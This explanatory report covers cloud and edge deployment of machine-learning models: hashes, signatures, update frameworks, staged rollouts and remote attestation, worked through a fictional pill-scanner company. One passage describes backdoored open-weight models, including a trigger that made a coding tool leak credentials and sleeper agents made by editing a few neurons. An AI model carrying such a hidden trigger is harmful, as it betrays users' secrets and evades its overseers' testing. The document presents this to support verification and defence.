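# Edge and Cloud Deployment of Machine-Learning Models: Verification, Version Control and Trust

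## Cloud and edge deployment, and what it means to trust a model

Deployment means putting a trained machine-learning model into use. Training produces a large set of numbers, the model's weights, which the developer stores in one or more files called the model artefact. To get an answer, a computer must load the artefact and run an input through it, a step called inference. The operator is whoever controls the computer that runs the model, and may be neither the model's developer nor its user. In cloud deployment, the computer is in a data centre that the operator controls, and users reach it over a network. In edge deployment, copies of the model run on or near the devices that collect the data, for example in phones, cars and cameras or on a hospital's own server.

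Where a model runs determines who can inspect and change it. A company that keeps its model in one data centre can check the file on its own disks and replace it the same day. If copies are on a million phones, the company depends on those phones to report which model they have and to install a replacement.

### Four arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the user sends text or a picture to a cloud service and gets an answer back. The model's developer may run the service, but many hosting firms also serve open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and these firms may have no connection to the developer. Sometimes requests also pass through a third party. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes gateways that offer models from competing vendors at a single address, so the model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. A gateway may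 replace the requested model for all traffic or only a fraction of it, whether because of misconfiguration, cost-cutting or deceit.

A model can also run on a customer's own server, for example in a factory or a bank. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Janapa Reddi places these servers, which have moderate computing power and sit in controlled buildings, between the data centre and the handheld device. The customer is the operator, and the developer may have no connection to the machine.

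On a consumer device, the model has to fit into a phone, a laptop or a pair of glasses. The smallest devices are microcontrollers with a few megabytes of memory, which can do little more than spot a spoken keyword. It is not obvious who operates a phone, because the owner holds the hardware but the firm that supplies the software usually decides what the phone loads.

The newest arrangement is decentralised inference, in which many independent parties serve a model from their own computers. *VeriLLM* (2025) presents it as a way for nodes that do not trust one another to work together, and says the main difficulty is showing that each node computed the right thing. Lin and Zhang (2026) propose such a market in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*. The owner of an idle graphics card signs a quote with a price and a list of models, and a gateway sends jobs to the card through a relay. The owner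 is paid after a waiting period, during which an auditor may check the work. An ordinary owner can read the prompts that arrive. An owner can also run a smaller model than the customer ordered and keep the difference in cost.

The published prices of BeeNet, a small live version of the scheme, illustrate that temptation. Lin and Zhang calculate that an owner earns 0.056 US dollars per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the electricity costs 0.078 dollars if the card handles one request at a time. The cost falls to 0.019 dollars or less only when the card processes requests in batches, so an honest owner with little traffic loses money.

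### Why developers move models to the edge

Engineers usually give delay as the first reason for edge deployment, since a car that has to recognise a pedestrian cannot wait for data to travel to a server and back. Connectivity is another reason. A drone inspecting a remote site may have no network, and IBM's practitioner guide, *Edge Deployment*, adds that some secure sites treat any link to a cloud server as a risk. Privacy matters most in regulated fields. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points to healthcare and finance, where regulation typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Edge deployment also reduces the cost of network traffic, which can be significant for a phone user on mobile data.

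However, a model's size limits where it can run. Janapa Reddi estimates that a model with fewer than a billion parameters (individual weights) takes up roughly 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes and suits a phone. One with 1 to 10 billion takes up 2 to 20 gigabytes and needs a high-end device or a dedicated graphics card. The largest models exceed 200 gigabytes and run in the cloud.

Developers therefore shrink models, most often by quantisation, which means storing each number with fewer bits (8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32). This changes the outputs slightly, often with little loss of quality. But Janapa Reddi notes that some users of 4-bit chat models report repetitive or garbled text, and that early evidence suggests compression can weaken a model's safeguards against toxic output. If so, the results of a safety test on the full-size model do not necessarily apply to the compressed copy on the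 phone.

### What a model's name leaves out

Gemini Nano is the model Google supplies with Chrome for tasks such as summarising a page. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser first runs a small graphics test on the user's machine. Depending on the result, it downloads a larger variant (Google's example is 4 billion parameters) or a smaller one (2 billion), or runs the model on the main processor. Two people using the same feature on the same web page, under the same model name, can therefore get answers from different models, one twice the size of the other. Some users did not know they had a model at all, and Android Authority reports that some were confused and annoyed in the spring of 2026 when a file of several gigabytes appeared on their computers.

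Cloud model names can be just as imprecise. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded in November 2026 that the name "chat-latest" now pointed to a new snapshot, a fixed version of a model, and that OpenAI would keep updating "chat-latest" regularly. The company recommends other names for production use. A researcher who writes only "tested on chat-latest" has not identified which version was tested.

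A hash identifies a model file more reliably than a name does, because it is a short fingerprint computed from the file and changes if any bit of the file changes. *Wactorz* (2026), a system for running software agents on scattered machines, ties every model version to the hash of its bytes, so that an agent which restarts or moves to another machine loads exactly the same file. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key, such as a person or a company, approved the file, and developers use signatures to protect updates. Neither a hash nor a signature is evidence that the model works well. Because quantisation changes the numbers stored in a model, a quantised copy has a different hash from the original, even if both have the same name.

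Suppose that the hash does match. The output still depends on the rest of the configuration, which is the artefact together with everything else that shapes what comes out: the runtime (the program that executes the model), the chip, the processing of the input, the settings and the prompts. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, writes this down as a tuple,

$$c = (k, d, f, \theta, p, e),$$

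where $k$ is the code, $d$ the data, $f$ the definitions by which raw data becomes model input, $\theta$ the weights, $p$ the prompts and $e$ the environment in which it all executes. Observable behaviour is a function $B(c)$ of the whole tuple, and to reproduce a past result an engineer has to fix every element. Alenezi has the entire life of a system in view, training included. For someone who is checking a copy that already runs, the training data has mostly done its work through $\theta$, and the other elements are the ones to watch.

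*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the widely used open-source runtime vLLM, shows how much they matter. It describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. The engineer used a benchmark that sends about 4,000 requests and counts how often the model makes a valid call to a tool, such as a search function. The model made 1,286 valid calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 when downloaded and run on vLLM.

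The main cause was that the runtime dropped an option that should have added a marker at the end of the prompt to open the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text. A second fault turned empty messages into stray code inside the prompt, and a third made vLLM discard calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. After Moonshot repaired the prompt template, the count rose to 1,007 according to the results table, or 971 according to the accompanying text. Both are more than four times the original figure. More than 300 malformed calls remained, partly because vLLM lacked a filter that Moonshot's service uses to stop the model from calling tools the user never offered. The filter is part of the official service's configuration, which does not come with the downloaded weights.

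Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the same problem from the developer's side. The company tested various hosts of its models and found widespread differences from its own service. It traced many of the complaints to wrong decoding settings, which control how freely a model departs from the most likely next word. Moonshot sells access to its own service and so has some interest in its rivals looking careless, but it published the tests so others can repeat them. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no such stake, concludes on his blog that even knowing a host's quantisation is not necessarily enough to predict how a model will perform there.

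On phones, the configuration also includes the operating system, so an app can lose part of its model in a system update even if its own code stays the same. Some app developers had trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model, for the language model built into Apple's systems. Each adapter fits only one version of that model. When a developer asked on Apple's forum for the tools to match the next system, the answer in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was that support for adapters had ended as of OS 27.

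### Four questions about a running model

Trusting a deployed model involves judging which artefact is running, how it is configured, whether it behaves like the version that somebody tested, and whether anyone can correct or withdraw it. In practice, a satisfactory answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a satisfactory answer to the others, and the answers look different to the developer, the user and an outside auditor.

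A developer who runs its own cloud service can look at its servers to see which model artefact is running, but the user sees only a name and some text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the auditor's task formally. The provider advertises a model that would produce output $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $P_{spec}(y|x)$, and the answers actually come from some distribution $P_{actual}(y|x)$. The auditor has to decide from samples whether the two distributions are the same, without accusing honest providers.

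When a downloaded model runs on a private server, the server's owner can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. An auditor can do the same if the owner grants access. The developer, however, can no longer see what is running. It can ask the machine for a report, but whoever controls the machine may be able to forge one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) partly addresses this problem. It is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Through remote attestation, such hardware can sign a statement of what the machine has loaded. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who reviewed 71 papers on the security of on-device models, caution that many studies have found ways around this kind of isolation.

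The configuration is harder to establish than the artefact, even for people trying to be open about it. In 2023 OpenAI began to attach a "system fingerprint" to its answers, a code representing the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other options on its servers (OpenAI, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). Customers could see from the code that something had changed, but not what, and they had to trust OpenAI to report the code accurately. Lin and Zhang propose a more detailed record, which the gateway signs before each job. It contains the hash of the weights, the versions of the runtime and of the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the settings. This record commits the operator to a configuration but doesn't prove that the operator ran it, so the scheme also needs audits.

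Differences among honest operators also make a cloud service harder to audit from outside. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that hosts choose their own decoding settings and add their own hidden instructions, usually without documenting either. An auditor who compares a host with a single reference set-up will accuse innocent firms, so the paper's method allows for a range of legitimate configurations and flags only behaviour that none of them explains.

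This tolerance lets some substitutions go undetected, though. In 13 of 16 test settings, a 200-request audit caught, at least 69% of the time, a host that swapped the model in 10% of answers. In one of the other three settings, it never caught the swap when the substitute was the model's previous release, served from its developer's platform with default settings. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the method can't be used on closed models.

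Knowing a model's exact artefact and configuration does not establish how it behaves, so someone still has to test it. Alenezi describes such a test as a gate that applies a set of measures, each with a threshold, to chosen examples. The gate is sound at level $\delta$ if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with a probability of at most $\delta$. A pass applies to the configuration tested, so strictly it no longer applies when the same weights run on another chip, although only measurement can show how often that makes a practical difference. A pass can also become invalid over time, since the inputs a model receives in use may drift away from the test examples.

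Cloud operators can watch for this in the traffic they receive. IBM notes that there is no direct reason for an edge deployment to send its inputs back to the developer, so the developer may never learn how accurate the model is in use. Users know only their own cases. An auditor who tests one phone learns only about phones with the same configuration, and needs to know how many there are.

Cloud and edge deployment differ most in how easily a model can be corrected. According to IBM, switching a model takes seconds, minutes or hours in the cloud. Across devices it often takes days or weeks, in some cases a year, and sometimes it never happens. These figures are rules of thumb, but Janapa Reddi describes the same result, in which the model in the field becomes "a distribution of versions". The developer of an open-weight model cannot fully withdraw it, because they cannot delete other people's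 copies.

Users may see that as an advantage. A cloud customer gets every change, wanted or not, perhaps without noticing, while the owner of a private copy can inspect the file, disconnect the machine and run the same model for ten years. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that local inference gives users direct control over the model and the data.

That is mostly right for the data, but it holds for the model only if the owner also controls the updates, which is often not the case on consumer devices. When Ellis (2025), in *Chrome Built-in-AI version control*, asked whether a user could install an older version of Gemini Nano, Thomas Steiner of Google replied that there was no way to keep using one. He added that users would not know when an update had happened, and that Google deliberately withheld the version number from web pages, though users can find it on an internal browser page. Chrome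 also deletes the model when disk space runs low, even mid-session. Although the model is stored on the user's own machine, the user has little more control over it than a cloud customer would.

### An invented example: replacing one faulty model

Imagine a company that has sold 100,000 handheld scanners to pharmacies. A scanner photographs a pill and names the drug. The company learns that its current model confuses two heart medicines. (The company and all its figures are fictional.)

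If the scanners only take the photograph and the model runs as a cloud service, engineers can fix a faulty model quickly. They load a corrected model beside it, test the new one in the single configuration they use, and switch traffic to it. If the new model fails, they switch back. A scanner without a connection gives no answer, which inconveniences the pharmacist but cannot cause the wrong drug to be dispensed.

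Now suppose the model runs on the company's fleet of scanners. Three model versions are in use because earlier updates never reached every scanner. The scanners use 4 types of chip, hold the model at 2 levels of precision and run 3 versions of the operating system, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 possible configurations. Some of them may not exist on any scanner, but the company has to find out which. If the confusion arises only in the newest model, at the lower precision, on one type of chip, then 3 of the 72 configurations have the fault. An engineer who picks up a scanner with any of the other 69 won't reproduce the complaint.

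The corrected model has to work on every combination of chip, precision and operating system, which requires 24 rounds of testing, compared with one in the cloud. During the update, four model versions are in use, so the number of possible configurations rises from 72 to 96 before it falls. The company uses a staged rollout, sending the update first to a random 1% of the fleet, or 1,000 scanners, and expanding only if no fault appears. If a rare configuration exists on only 100 scanners in the fleet, the chance that this sample includes none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the first stage can pass without testing a configuration on which the update will fail.

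After a week, 90,000 scanners have confirmed the update, and the company has heard nothing from the other 10,000. Some are in drawers, some are behind a network that blocks the update server, and some are used daily by pharmacists who never connect them and who may still be getting the wrong name for a heart medicine. The company cannot tell these cases apart. It could have designed the scanners to stop working after thirty days without contact. That would limit the danger from scanners that miss the update, but it would also shut off scanners every month in pharmacies with no reliable connection, which had the best reason to want the model on the device.

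## Signed models and controlled updates: what release design can guarantee

The fictional scanner company now has a corrected model to send to 100,000 scanners that are in other people's hands and on networks it does not run. The file passes through a download service, a pharmacy's router and the scanner's own storage, and somebody could alter it, swap it or hold it back at any of these points. Signatures, counters and checks on the device limit these risks. They can guarantee a good deal about which file the scanner loads, but very little about whether the model in it identifies pills correctly.

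### Signing the files

A large model usually consists of several files, such as weights split into pieces, a tokenizer and settings. A signing tool hashes each file, writes the names and hashes into a list, and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. The developer can sign with an ordinary key or with Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate for an identity such as an email address and records the signature in a public log. Whoever downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

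Checking a model takes time in proportion to its size. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, a small demonstration by one independent researcher, measured about 3.3 seconds for a file of one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). At that speed, a 2-gigabyte phone model takes about 6 seconds and a 100-gigabyte model about 5 minutes, which agrees with the "several minutes" that Spoczynski and Melara (2025) give for a 100-gigabyte model in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. A five-minute delay hardly matters at installation, but it matters to a cloud operator who starts extra servers when traffic rises. The operator could avoid repeating the delay by checking the file once and trusting the disk from then on, but somebody could then change the file between the check and its use.

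Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose hashing the model on the graphics processor that will run it. They build a Merkle tree by hashing small pieces of the model, then hashing pairs of those hashes, and so on until one hash remains. If fine-tuning changes one piece out of 100,000, updating the tree requires recomputing only the hashes between that piece and the top, which number about 17.

They expect signing to take seconds instead of minutes, which is plausible. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte is harder to believe, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 terabyte per second, the lower end of their own figure for graphics memory. They also say tamper-proof verification will need future Intel hardware.

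The original developer's signature does not cover a quantised copy, so a volunteer who publishes one has to sign it separately. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a deployed model may have passed through a data supplier, a base-model developer, a fine-tuning team and an optimiser, each of whom would have to vouch for their own step in a compound signature. Their framework does not implement compound signatures.

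A model bill of materials can record these steps. It is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including the base model, datasets, software and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. If somebody finds a flaw in a base model, a company with good bills can use them to find every product derived from it. But a bill contains only what its author put there. Dhekne cites earlier research in which tools that reconstructed lists of Python packages from project files left out packages or got their versions wrong. A signature would make the author accountable for such a list, but the list could still be incomplete.

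### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Microsoft presents it as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies advise readers to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does, because, in the guidance's words, "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If no signature exists, the company should record the file's integrity as an open risk.

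Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. When the researchers ran the altered model inside a coding tool, it revealed a project's credentials once the trigger appeared.

Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger is unlikely to find it. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. Comparing the altered copy's hash with the one Alibaba published would reveal the change immediately, whatever the trigger. Help Net Security also reports an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that altered about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which a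 hash comparison would detect as reliably as a complete replacement.

Still, the comparison helps only a buyer who knows whose hash to expect. An attacker can publish the altered model under a new name and sign it, and the signature will be valid. A signature also doesn't help if the original developer trained on poisoned data. Inspecting the weights may offer another defence. Microsoft reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a model into a sleeper agent, and that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. This concerns only one kind of edit, so behavioural tests remain necessary, and the guidance does not suggest otherwise. After the guidance came out, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for such tests, in December 2026. It uses the same taxonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

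Many models have no signature to check. Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosts more than 2 million models, and their descriptions may be false. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a tool that tries to establish a model's ancestry from the files themselves. It first compares the architectures of two models. If that is inconclusive, it compares their weights, for example the geometric relations between the numbers that represent each token, which fine-tuning tends to preserve.

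The first stage looks risky because it classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related, even though two teams can train the same published architecture independently. More importantly, showing that two models are related does not show that they are identical. Alibaba's model and ProjectDiscovery's backdoored copy are related, so a tool that reported this would be correct but would not protect the buyer.

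### Checks before loading

A signature can cover more than the weights. For the pill scanners, the company would sign a manifest with an entry for each supported build of the model, listing its hash and size, the chip it runs on, the permitted versions of the runtime and operating system, and the matching list of drug names. The scanner finds an entry that fits its hardware before it downloads anything, then checks the downloaded file's size and hash before loading it.

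Model files should be checked before loading because some can run code as they load. Pickle, a common Python format, allows this, so a later check may come too late. F5, a security vendor, advises companies to pin trusted versions, scan files before use and prefer formats such as Safetensors that hold only data.

An ordinary manifest works only if the software on the device enforces it, and a customer who controls the machine can remove the check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes how OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, has tried to make the manifest harder to bypass. Under its Weight Custody Manifest, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves through remote attestation that it meets the developer's conditions. A separate key broker checks the proof and releases the decryption key, and the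 developer can withdraw access later.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The public version is a developer preview. Its 91 tests use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, so outsiders can use them to check the protocol's logic but not their own machines.

### A genuine file can be the wrong one

A signature does not expire, so if the company signed the faulty pill model last year, that signature remains valid after the corrected model comes out.

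Dhekne tested a tool that stores a model beside a manifest and can authenticate the manifest with a secret key. In eight test scenarios, the tool rejected a modified model, an edited hash, an unsigned replacement and a replacement signed with the wrong key. It accepted the other four. Two of these involved unsigned manifests, and in the third a holder of the secret key forged a replacement. In the fourth, somebody restored an older model with its older manifest, both genuine, and the tool could not detect that a newer pair existed. Preventing this replay would require evidence of freshness, such as a version counter or a trusted timestamp. Dhekne had predicted all eight results and counts the four acceptances as known limits of the design.

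An attacker who controls a pharmacy's network but has none of the company's keys can still misuse files the company has signed. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers the scanner last year's model as an update. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps repeating yesterday's genuine reply that no update is available. The attacker can also mix files from different releases, which may be the most harmful of the three. The model outputs a number, which the scanner looks up in a list of drug names. If the new release inserts a drug near the top of that list, a scanner using the old weights with the new list will misname every drug below it, even though the company signed both files.

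### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software updates, based on a design that Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and Dingledine published in 2010. They assumed that attackers would eventually steal some of a developer's keys, and tried to limit the damage from each theft. TUF therefore divides signing among four roles with separate keys. Each role signs small metadata files, each with a version number and an expiry date.

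| Role | What the role signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that belong to every role | Continued use of a stolen key after the developer replaces it |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file on offer | Installation of a file the developer never approved |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets metadata that belong together | Mixing of files from different releases |
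| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot, signed again at short intervals | Hiding a new release for long |

Suppose a scanner last accepted timestamp number 210. In a rollback attack, it receives number 180 and rejects it because it is lower. In a freeze attack, it receives number 210 again, which is acceptable. But if the company makes each timestamp expire after one day, the scanner can report the next day that it has no current information, although it cannot tell whether an attacker or a broken server is responsible.

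The snapshot protects against mixing mismatched versions. One team at the company may sign the weights and another the list of drug names, each in its own targets file. The snapshot specifies which versions of the two files go together, and the scanner rejects any other pair.

The counters depend on the scanner's memory. A new or factory-reset scanner has not accepted any timestamp yet, so only the expiry dates protect it from an old release.

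The developer has to keep the timestamp key on a connected server, because the server signs with it every day. A thief who takes that key can keep presenting an old snapshot as current until the snapshot expires, but cannot add a new model, because that requires the targets key, which the developer can keep offline. Root keys are best divided among several people, with, say, three of five required to sign. If an attacker gets the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, TUF offers no protection until the root key holders replace those three keys.

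### Uptane

A modern car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and their software has to work together. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute adapted TUF for cars, calling the result Uptane. It uses two repositories. The image repository describes every approved file, and these descriptions are signed with keys that the manufacturer keeps offline. The director repository, which keeps its keys online, receives a signed list of the software already on a car's computers and selects which approved files that car should install.

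A computer that performs Uptane's full verification installs a file only if the two repositories agree on it, so an attacker who breaks into the director can choose only among genuine files. The attacker could still cause harm, for instance by pairing a pedestrian-detection model with camera software that delivers pictures in a different format. Uptane's metadata can narrow the choice further by naming the hardware each file is meant for and giving each file a release counter. The smallest computers may lack the capacity for full verification and check only the director's signature, so they would install anything signed with a stolen director key.

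For a fleet of models, the signed list of installed software is as useful as the protection against attack, because it shows the developer who has which version. Without remote attestation, however, a compromised computer can still sign a false list.

TUF and Uptane handle a model like any other file. Their guarantees come from analysing the protocol, and they hold only if the developer protects the keys and the device follows the protocol.

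### Devices that come back after months

Expiry dates work least well for devices that rarely connect. After a scanner has spent eight months in a drawer, all the update metadata it holds has expired, but it can still run the old model, because expiry in TUF governs only what the scanner will accept as current information about updates.

When the scanner does connect, the company may have replaced its root keys several times. TUF lets the scanner catch up by downloading each root file in turn and checking that it was signed with keys listed in the previous one. The intermediate files may have expired, as long as the last one has not. This works only if the company has kept every root file issued since the scanner left the factory.

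The scanner's clock can cause more trouble than its keys. Some cheap devices reset their clocks to a factory date when the battery runs out. If that date is years in the past, no file appears to have expired. An attacker can then offer any release from the past eight months, because the scanner's counters stopped when it went into the drawer. A clock that runs far ahead makes the scanner reject good updates. Uptane provides for a trusted source of time, such as a server that signs the current time for the vehicle, and a device like this scanner needs one before it can use expiry dates.

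Some pharmacies never connect their scanners, and a technician brings updates on a memory stick. A timestamp that lasts one day will have expired before the technician arrives. The company could let it last 30 days, but an attacker could then hide a new release for up to 30 days. It makes sense to give the offline pharmacies separate metadata that lasts longer, so that the connected ones keep the one-day limit.

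### Switching over and going back

A well-designed device stores the new model beside the old one, checks it, loads it and runs it on a few fixed pictures with known answers. If the results are acceptable, the device makes the new model active but keeps the old one for a trial period. If the new model then crashes or fails to start, the device switches back without waiting for instructions from a server it may not be able to reach. It has to restore the old list of drug names and the old settings along with the weights, or it will create the mixture that the snapshot is meant to prevent.

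Keeping the old model until the new one works requires space for both. A phone with a 2-gigabyte model needs 4 gigabytes during the update. A device without that much room has to overwrite the old copy, so if the new one fails, it has no working model until the next download.

Returning to an older version also conflicts with protection against rollback. The scanner cannot recover from a bad update if it forbids older versions as soon as it installs a new one. But if it always permits them, an attacker who can make the new model fail, perhaps by cutting the power each time it starts, can bring back the old flaw. A common compromise is to permit the old version during the trial period and forbid it afterwards, which leaves some risk during the trial.

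The developer may also want to return the whole fleet to the previous model. TUF allows this because its version numbers apply to the signed metadata, not the models. The developer can publish new metadata with a higher version number that names the previous model as the current one. An attacker cannot do this without the keys. For the pill scanners, though, the previous model confuses two heart medicines. If the corrected model fails too, it may be better to send a small update that makes the scanner give no answer for those two drugs.

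### When the file stays the same and its surroundings change

An operating-system update can change how a scanner resizes photographs before the model receives them, and no check of the model file will reveal it.

Dhekne built Modelstamp mainly to make this kind of change visible. When a developer saves a model, the tool records the file's hash along with the versions of Python and of certain software packages. Before loading the model again, it compares the record with the current machine. For a model $A$, the tool selects a set of relevant packages $R(A)$ and reports

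$$D = \{\, p \in R(A) : v_p \neq v'_p \ \text{or}\ p\ \text{is missing} \,\},$$

where $v_p$ is the recorded version of package $p$ and $v'_p$ the current one. In one test, Dhekne saved a model under version 1.5.1 of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and checked it under version 1.5.2. The tool reported the change, and it still named only scikit-learn when six unrelated packages had changed as well. All 14 scenarios of this kind came out as predicted.

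Dhekne describes this as a check that the tool follows its own rules, not an estimate of how many harmful changes it would find in practice. The tool tracks nine packages, none of them a major neural-network framework such as PyTorch, and it does not record graphics drivers. By default it prints a warning and loads the model anyway. Dhekne did not measure whether any of the version changes altered a prediction. The demonstration does show that detecting a changed environment takes few resources. Finding out whether the change matters requires running the model again, so the scanner company should test an operating-system update as it would a new release.

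### How many devices to try first

Since no signature can rule out a fault in an approved model, the developer also needs a staged rollout, and has to decide how large its first stage should be. If a fault affects a share $p$ of the fleet, the chance that it appears at least once among $n$ randomly chosen devices is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the developer needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

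The company therefore needs to test 2,995 randomly chosen scanners to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.1% of them. For a small fault rate $p$, the number needed is about $3/p$. If 1,000 random scanners show no fault, the company can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 300 faulty scanners in its fleet.

Now suppose the fault affects 10% of the devices with one chip variant, and this variant makes up 1% of the fleet. The fault again affects 0.1% of the whole fleet, so a random sample still needs 2,995 devices. A sample drawn only from the variant needs 29, because $p$ is 0.1 there. The random sample contains about 30 devices of that variant on average, and the other 2,965 or so do not help find this fault.

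Choosing test devices by configuration saves effort when some variants are rare. If the variant with the problem makes up 0.1% of the fleet, a random sample needs almost 30,000 devices, while 29 devices of that variant are enough. The method saves little when all variants are equally common, because the developer rarely knows in advance which one has the problem and so has to test them all. With 100 such variants, testing 29 of each takes 2,900 devices, hardly fewer than a random sample needs.

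The scanner company has 24 combinations of chip, precision and operating system to cover, so 29 of each comes to 696 scanners. Consider a combination that exists on only 100 scanners, 10 of which would fail. A random first stage of 1,000 scanners has about a 10% chance of including one of those 10. The group of 696 has a 97% chance, with fewer scanners at risk. (If the fault also depends on which of the three old model versions a scanner is replacing, there are 72 groups and the company needs 2,088 scanners.)

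These figures assume that every affected device shows its fault during the trial and that somebody notices, but a wrong drug name produces no error message. If only one affected scanner in five leads to a report, the visible rate in the group falls from 10% to 2%, and the number of scanners needed rises from 29 to 149. Unrelated failures can also be mistaken for faults in the update. If 1% of scanners crash in any given week, a group of 29 has a 25% chance of at least one crash even when the update has no fault, and among 24 such groups at least one crash is almost certain. The company therefore has to compare each group with scanners of the same configuration that have not yet received the update.

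The scanners also have to be chosen at random within each group, and the rollout has to wait for them to install the update. The first devices to install it tend to be well charged and well connected, and they may not be the ones on which it fails.

The same formula applies to requests in the cloud. A fault that affects one request in a thousand has a 95% chance of appearing within 2,995 requests, which a busy service may receive in seconds.

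An edge developer should choose its test groups by device configuration. An update can fail on one chip or runtime and work on all the others, and a random sample may include few or no devices with a rare configuration. To form these groups, the developer needs to know each device's configuration, and usually the only source is the device's own report.

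## Remote attestation: what a device can prove about what it runs

A scanner's report that it holds the corrected model is weak evidence, because someone may have altered the software that writes the report. With remote attestation, the processor signs a record of what the machine has loaded, using a secret key that the chip's maker stored in a part of the processor ordinary programs cannot read. Altered software therefore cannot forge the signed record. The company still has to trust the chip and a small amount of protected code, but not everything else on the scanner.

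### From challenge to key

Suppose a scanner needs the key that decrypts the new pill model. The company's verifier, a program that checks such requests, first sends the scanner a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The scanner must include that number in its signed report. Otherwise, a scanner that had been tampered with could resend a report from last month, when its software was still sound.

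The scanner builds this record each time it starts. A small program built into the chip at the factory runs first. Before it hands control to the firmware, it hashes the firmware and adds the hash to a protected register. The firmware does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the program that runs the model. Engineers call this process measured boot and each hash a measurement. The order matters because a malicious operating system gains control only after the firmware has recorded its hash.

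Most phones also check themselves as they start. Google's *Android Security Explained* (2026) describes how a phone that finds unauthorised changes warns its user and can refuse to boot. Measured start-up doesn't stop the device from booting, but keeps a record for someone elsewhere to judge.

The chip then signs the register's value together with the challenge. The verifier checks the signature, traces the signing key through a chain of certificates to the chip's maker, and checks that the key hasn't been revoked. It then compares the measurements with its reference values, which are the hashes of approved software. If all these checks pass, it releases what the scanner requested, which could be a key, the model or a patient's data.

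A tampered scanner could still forward the challenge to an honest scanner and present that scanner's report as its own. To prevent this, each scanner creates a new key pair inside its protected area and includes the public key in its report. The verifier encrypts its reply with that key, so only the scanner that produced the report can read it.

Android has a version of this protocol for protected virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the phone's main operating system cannot read. According to the Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation*, a program in such a machine submits an outsider's challenge and receives a private key that only that machine has, with certificates for the matching public key. The last certificate lists every software package the machine has loaded, with a hash of its code, a security version and a hash that identifies the authority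 behind it. A server run by Google or another provisioning service vets only one small intermediate virtual machine on the phone, which then checks the others.

### How one change alters the final value

A chip has few registers and loads many programs, so it folds each measurement into the previous value:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $m$ is the new measurement, $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, and $H$ is a hash function. The register returns to zero when the machine restarts. In between, software can extend it by this rule but cannot write a value of its choice into it.

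As a toy example of the effect, let $H$ multiply the old register by 7, add the measurement and keep the remainder after division by 97. The approved firmware has the measurement 12, the operating system 45 and the model-running program 83.

| Start-up | After first component | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three approved | 12 | 32 | 16 |
| Operating system changed from 45 to 46 | 12 | 33 | 23 |
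| Firmware and operating system in reverse order | 45 | 36 | 44 |

The changed operating system leads to a different final value even though the component after it is genuine. With this toy function, an attacker could hide the change by adding a third component with the measurement 76, which would bring 33 back to 16. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that nobody knows a practical way to find such a component.

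A wrong final value shows that something differs but not what, so the device also sends a log of the separate measurements. The log needs no protection, because the verifier can recompute the chain from it and compare the result with the signed register. If somebody has edited the log, the two values will not match.

### Where the model enters the report

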